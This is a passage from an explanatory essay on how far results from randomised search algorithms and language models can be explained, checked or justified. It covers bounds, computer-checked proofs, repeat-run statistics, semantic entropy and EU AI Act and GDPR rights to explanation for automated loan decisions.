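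4. *Generalise.* The researchers derive rules for each class and put them into the next requests to the model.

Problem classes matter because no algorithm is best on every problem. A rule such as "restarts help on rugged problems" can be true even if restarts make no difference on average across all problems.

No experiment supports the proposal, and the second step will be harder than it was for CMA-ES. Each component of CMA-ES had a switch, so the researchers could try every combination. A program that a language model writes from scratch has no such switches, so someone has to decide which lines form a component and what should replace them when they are removed. Different choices can give different explanations.

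### Does the model's stated reason explain the gain?

Language models can also explain their changes. *MeEvo* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the model's explanation of every program it writes, along with the program's score and any errors. After every two generations of ordinary variation, the model reviews this history, notes what seems to have worked and uses those notes to write new programs. On five optimisation problems, MeEvo found better solutions than the other language-model systems tested, and its results varied less between runs.

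This result suggests that the saved history helps the search, but it does not show that the reasons are true. Suppose the model writes, "I added restarts so that the search can escape local optima", and the score rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The rise may be due to luck or to another change in the same edit, and the restarts may never have happened. In the benchmarking study, for example, the best version of CMA-ES for a simple function included a restart method that was never used, so switching it off would have changed nothing.

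One can ask why the model proposed restarts or why the score went up. The first question concerns the model's internal computation and is as difficult as it was for written reasoning in general. The second is much easier, because anyone can edit the program and run it again. Suppose the edit also made the search take smaller steps:

| Program | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 |
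| Restarts only | 0.50 |
| Smaller steps only | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.56 |

With these results, the smaller steps explain the gain and the stated reason is wrong. If the two changes helped only when combined, the stated reason would be incomplete. With averages of 25 runs and the standard deviation of 0.05 assumed above, the difference of 0.06 would be about four times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to luck. A log of how often the program restarted would be an easy first check.

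### What engineers asked for

Few of these methods have reached the people who would use the results. In May 2026, Stegherr, Heider and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization*, collected the requirements of experts at the University of Augsburg for five problems in engineering and medical imaging. All five wanted a good solution quickly and some explanation of it, but they wanted different things explained:

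| Problem | Search process | Result | Choice of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating a robot arm that draws with a pen | | Yes | |
| Placing fibre patches in a composite part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding the best shape for a hole in a plate | Yes | | Yes |
| Imaging the body with electric currents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modelling how a radioactive tracer spreads in the body | | Yes | |

Engineers have an intuition about where fibre patches should go, so they need a convincing reason when the algorithm puts one somewhere unexpected. For the patches and for imaging with electric currents, the experts also required very similar solutions from run to run. Stegherr and colleagues point out that an evolutionary algorithm cannot guarantee this, although repeated runs can show how similar its solutions usually are. They recommend explaining the search process with trajectory networks, and the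 settings with tests for bias and analyses of components.

Experts on four of the problems wanted to know how much of the search space the algorithm had explored. For the robot arm, they would trust a solution more if the search had covered the space well. The smallest network in that problem has about 50 parameters. Even splitting each parameter's range into just two halves gives about a million billion regions, and a search that tries 200,000 solutions can visit at most 2 in every 10 billion of them. Coverage would therefore always be close to zero, whether the solution was good or bad. Reporting how many independent runs found solutions of similar quality would be more informative.

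At first, none of the experts thought it relevant to analyse the problem's landscape, for example how many local optima it has. Some became more interested after the researchers explained what such an analysis could show, but they first wanted to see it applied to their own problems. The study covers only five problems at one university, so we cannot infer from it how common these wishes are. Stegherr and colleagues also looked for earlier studies that used evolutionary algorithms on the same or similar problems. Most focused on performance, and none made a dedicated effort to explain the search or its results.

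## What can be offered when the process cannot be fully explained?

When a full account of the process would be too long to read, as Suzuki and Wang's theorem implies for some complex tasks, a company can still justify the result. For example, an engineer who wonders why an algorithm put a fibre patch in an unexpected place might be as satisfied with proof that no other placement would be much better as with an account of the search. The company can also report how often repeated runs agree, or keep a record that others can inspect.

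### How much better could the result be?

Suppose a delivery van starts at depot A, visits stops B, C, D and E, and returns. A randomised search proposes the tour A–B–C–D–E–A, whose roads are 20, 22, 18, 23 and 22 km long, 105 km in total. To judge this tour without trying all the others, the company can calculate a lower bound, a length that no tour can beat. Every tour uses two roads at each stop, one to arrive and one to leave, so it can't do better than the two shortest roads there:

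| Stop | Two shortest roads | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17 km to C, 20 km to B | 37 |
| B | 20 km to A, 22 km to C | 42 |
| C | 17 km to A, 18 km to D | 35 |
| D | 18 km to C, 23 km to E | 41 |
| E | 22 km to A, 23 km to D | 45 |

The sums add up to 200 km. Adding up a tour's roads town by town counts each road twice, once at each end, so no tour can be shorter than 100 km. The proposed tour is therefore at most 5 per cent longer than the shortest one. This holds whatever the seed was, and would hold even if someone had picked the tour at random.

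A tour can be the shortest possible and still be longer than the bound. If the remaining roads are 30 km (A–D), 31 km (C–E), 34 km (B–D) and 35 km (B–E), comparing all 12 possible tours shows that 105 km is the shortest. The bound is lower because the roads it counts do not form a tour. Specialised software calculates much tighter bounds. The World TSP, a challenge maintained by the mathematician William Cook, is to find a short tour of 1,904,711 places on Earth. Keld Helsgaun's best tour, found with a heuristic that uses random draws, is within 0.05 per cent of a proved lower bound.

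For delivery routes with time windows and several vans, good bounds are harder to get, and a bound that leaves room for a 30 per cent improvement is not very reassuring. A bound also applies only to the problem as the company described it. If someone forgot to include the drivers' breaks, the plan may be optimal but still unusable. The survey *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason for wanting explanations as well, since they can reveal that a solution exploits an error in the problem's definition.

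### Which parts make a solution good?

If the driver asks why the van has to go from C to D, we can use the same kind of bound to explain. Without that road, the two shortest roads at C would add up to 39 km and those at D to 53 km, raising the total to 216 km and the bound to 108 km. Every tour that avoids C–D is therefore longer than the 105 km tour already found, so C–D must be part of every shortest tour. Zhou and colleagues connect such critical components with the backbone, which in a logic problem, for example, is the set of statements that are true in every solution.

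Real problems are usually too large for such a clean argument, so researchers look for patterns in the solutions that a search has tried. Alexander Brownlee and colleagues fit a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts a solution's quality from its variables. They then probe the surrogate to find which variables matter most and which matter only in combination. Martin Fyvie and colleagues apply a statistical technique called multiple correspondence analysis to the solutions from a run to find which variables mattered at different stages. For problems with several objectives, Zhou and colleagues describe "innovisation", a search for design principles that the best compromises share.

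Catalano, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Potentially Explanatory Patterns via Partial Solutions*, look for small combinations of choices that tend to occur in good solutions. In a delivery plan, such a partial solution might be "Riverside and Hill are on the same van". Suppose the search tried 1,000 plans, and the 200 with this pairing cost 4,100 euros on average, while the other 800 averaged 4,400.

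The pairing may not be what saved the 300 euros. A search doesn't sample plans evenly, and it may have found this pairing late in the run, when most other parts of the plan had already improved. The company can test this on the final plan, which costs 4,000 euros. Moving Hill to another van raises the cost to 4,180 euros. But if the search can then rearrange everything else while keeping the two stops apart, it may find a plan for 4,010 euros. In that case, keeping them apart costs at most 10 euros more, and the company can probably agree to the driver's request.

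This kind of analysis explains why a plan is cheap but not why the search returned it. If another plan with quite different routes also costs 4,000 euros, only the history of the run can explain why the company got one and not the other.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 without knowing how someone found the two factors. Computer-checked proofs allow the same kind of confirmation for results that take millions of steps. In the language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. It gives the same result for the same file every time, even if a language model wrote the file by sampling tokens.

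On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Such a check requires only the file, not Claude's parameters, its chain of thought or a record of its random draws.

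People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, because the kernel would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. They can do this by reading some definitions rather than 17 million lines. Passing the kernel's check also doesn't help anyone understand why the hypothesis is true. A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days later, but even that would fill 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

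Randomness does no harm when a reliable checker can reject the failed attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent probability of producing a valid proof, 500 independent attempts will produce at least one with a probability of 99.3 per cent. But no program can check whether an applicant ought to get a loan, so if the bank ran the model until a report recommended approval, it would get an approval for almost anyone. A program can check only parts of the report, such as whether the debts add up and whether the stated income matches the payslips.

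### How often does the answer recur?

Where nobody can check the answer directly, the bank can at least measure how much it depends on chance. In 100 runs on the first applicant's form, the model recommended rejection 70 times. The usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval, with p as the observed share and n as the number of runs, gives:

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.70 ± 1.96 · √(0.70 · 0.30/100) = 0.70 ± 0.09

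The bank can report a rejection rate of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 61 to 79. If it repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs. Each run must use a fresh random seed, and the result applies only to that version of the model, that prompt and those sampling settings.

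The formula fails when all the runs agree, because it then gives an interval of zero width. A model that approves an application 3 per cent of the time will still reject it every time in about 5 per cent of 100-run tests. After 100 rejections in 100 runs, the bank can therefore say only that the chance of approval is probably below 3 per cent.

It could also decide by majority vote across the runs. With a true rejection rate of 70 per cent, a majority of 11 runs would approve the application about 8 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 runs less than once in 10,000 times. Voting makes the decision almost repeatable, as temperature zero does, but it selects the most frequent recommendation, while temperature zero selects the most probable token at each step. Voting doesn't help much with close cases. If the rejection rate is 52 per cent, 101 runs still end in approval about a third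 of the time.

### Counting meanings instead of words

Longer answers are harder to count, because two runs rarely use the same words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, count meanings instead:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "She has worked there for 14 months" implies "She has worked there for less than two years", but not the other way round, so these two would go into different groups.
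3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p(c) · log2 p(c), where p(c) is the probability of meaning c, which one can estimate by its share of the answers.

Suppose someone asks the bank's model ten times for the main weakness of an application. The weakness given is the short time in the job in five answers, the low savings in three and the existing debts in two, and no two answers have the same wording. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 3.32 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an entropy of 1.49 bits, which would fall to 0 if all ten answers meant the same.

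High semantic entropy is a warning that the model may be making the answer up, since another draw would have produced a different claim. Farquhar and colleagues found that it helped predict which answers were wrong. But the value can be low because a few runs missed rare answers. A meaning with a probability of 5 per cent will be absent from ten runs about 60 per cent of the time. The grouping also relies on a second language model to judge which answers imply each other, and that model makes mistakes.

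### Why a stable answer can be wrong

Farquhar and colleagues limit their method to errors that vary from draw to draw. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data may repeat it in every draw, in which case the semantic entropy will be zero.

All 100 runs use the same parameters and the same prompt, so they can all make the same mistake. If 11 independent judges were each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 92 per cent of the time. But if a model always answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and always gets the other 30 per cent wrong, a majority of 11 runs, or even 11,000, is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single run. If the bank's model misreads a monthly income as a yearly one, it may reject the applicant every time, and the interval around its rejection rate will be narrow despite the error.

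Runs of a search algorithm can also agree on a bad answer, for instance because they all get stuck at the same local optimum or because the algorithm is biased towards the centre of the map. A lower bound on the tour length gives some protection. If 50 runs all return a 130 km tour and the bound is 100 km, their agreement doesn't show whether a shorter tour exists, so the company has a reason to try another algorithm. For a loan decision, the closest equivalent is to compare the model's recommendations with what happened to past borrowers. This can show that the model is often wrong about people with short job histories, but not whether it was wrong about this applicant.

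### Records in place of explanations

The High-Level Expert Group on AI advised the European Commission before it drafted the AI Act. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) accepts that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases, the group wrote, other measures may be required, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. The group also wrote that how much explanation is needed should depend on the context and on how serious a wrong output would be.

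The AI Act makes traceability a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include those in its Annex III, such as AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. *Article 12*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system is on the market and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. According to another page from the Institute, the logs must be kept for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions that provide these systems must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires of them.

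Article 12 gives a detailed list of what logs must contain only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance. These must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified it. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The Act doesn't mention random seeds or sampling settings, so a bank could plausibly keep logs of its loan reports that nobody could use to replay a run.

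If a bank rejects a loan application that 30 of 100 other runs would have approved, it can't learn this from a log of the original run, even one that allows exact replay. The bank would have to run the application another 100 times and log those results too.

### When the duties apply

The logging duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

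The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most Annex III systems. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

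It is less clear when this right takes effect. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the remaining provisions that were not postponed apply from 2 August 2026. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from an Austrian ministry, had already given that date for Article 86. But the right depends on whether a system counts as high-risk, and according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the classification rules do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) adds that the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities have until August 2030 to comply in any case. An applicant who relies on Article 86 in late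 2026 therefore probably has a formal right that is hard to enforce.

In the meantime she can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them rests solely on automated processing. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, but it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, it may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

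| Rule | What the applicant or auditor can expect | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but probably of little use for Annex III systems before 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs of a high-risk system's operation | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |

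### If a rerun could have decided otherwise

An Austrian woman relied on the GDPR after a mobile operator refused her a contract. In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that people need information about how an automated decision was made so that they can express their point of view and contest it. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data about them would have led to a different result. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

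The judgment does not discuss systems that draw at random, and its suggestion does not suit them well. The bank's model approves the same form in 30 per cent of runs, so the result can change even when the data do not. To follow the Court's suggestion accurately, the bank would have to tell her how much a change in her data would shift the probability of approval. The Court also requires the company to describe the procedure it actually applied. If that procedure included a random draw that could reverse the outcome, a description that omits the draw seems inaccurate. No court seems to have decided this yet. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) found that even the basic European and French terms for explaining algorithms have several meanings.

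A bank might reply that human decisions are no better explained. The law firm Debevoise makes a similar argument in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025). It distinguishes knowing how a model works internally from "rationale explainability", which means identifying the main factors behind a decision. US credit law requires lenders to state the specific reasons for a refusal, but not how they weighed every factor. A loan officer couldn't give those weights either, and may not know how much her general view of the economy influenced her. Debevoise concludes that, for most decisions, generative AI can already meet the standard people expect of one another.

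This is persuasive about inner workings but less so about chance. Two loan officers may disagree about the same application, and the same officer might decide differently later the same day. But nobody can have her decide the same case 100 times without remembering it, while the bank can run its model 100 times in minutes. "Mainly because of your 14 months in the job" might be a fair summary of why rejection was likely, but on its own it also suggests that rejection was certain, when three runs in ten would have approved the application. The consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, and the rejection rate is probably this applicant's most effective argument.

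This doesn't mean she should be entitled to another run. With a 30 per cent chance of approval each time, five more runs would give her at least one approval 83 per cent of the time, and persistent applicants would do better than equally creditworthy ones who accept the first answer. The bank could instead fix the number of runs in advance and send an application to a loan officer whenever the runs split more evenly than, say, 90 to 10. The GDPR already gives people the right to have a human review most of the fully automated decisions it allows. The officer should see the split as well as the report, because a well-written report for rejection is just as convincing when 30 of 100 runs would have led to approval.
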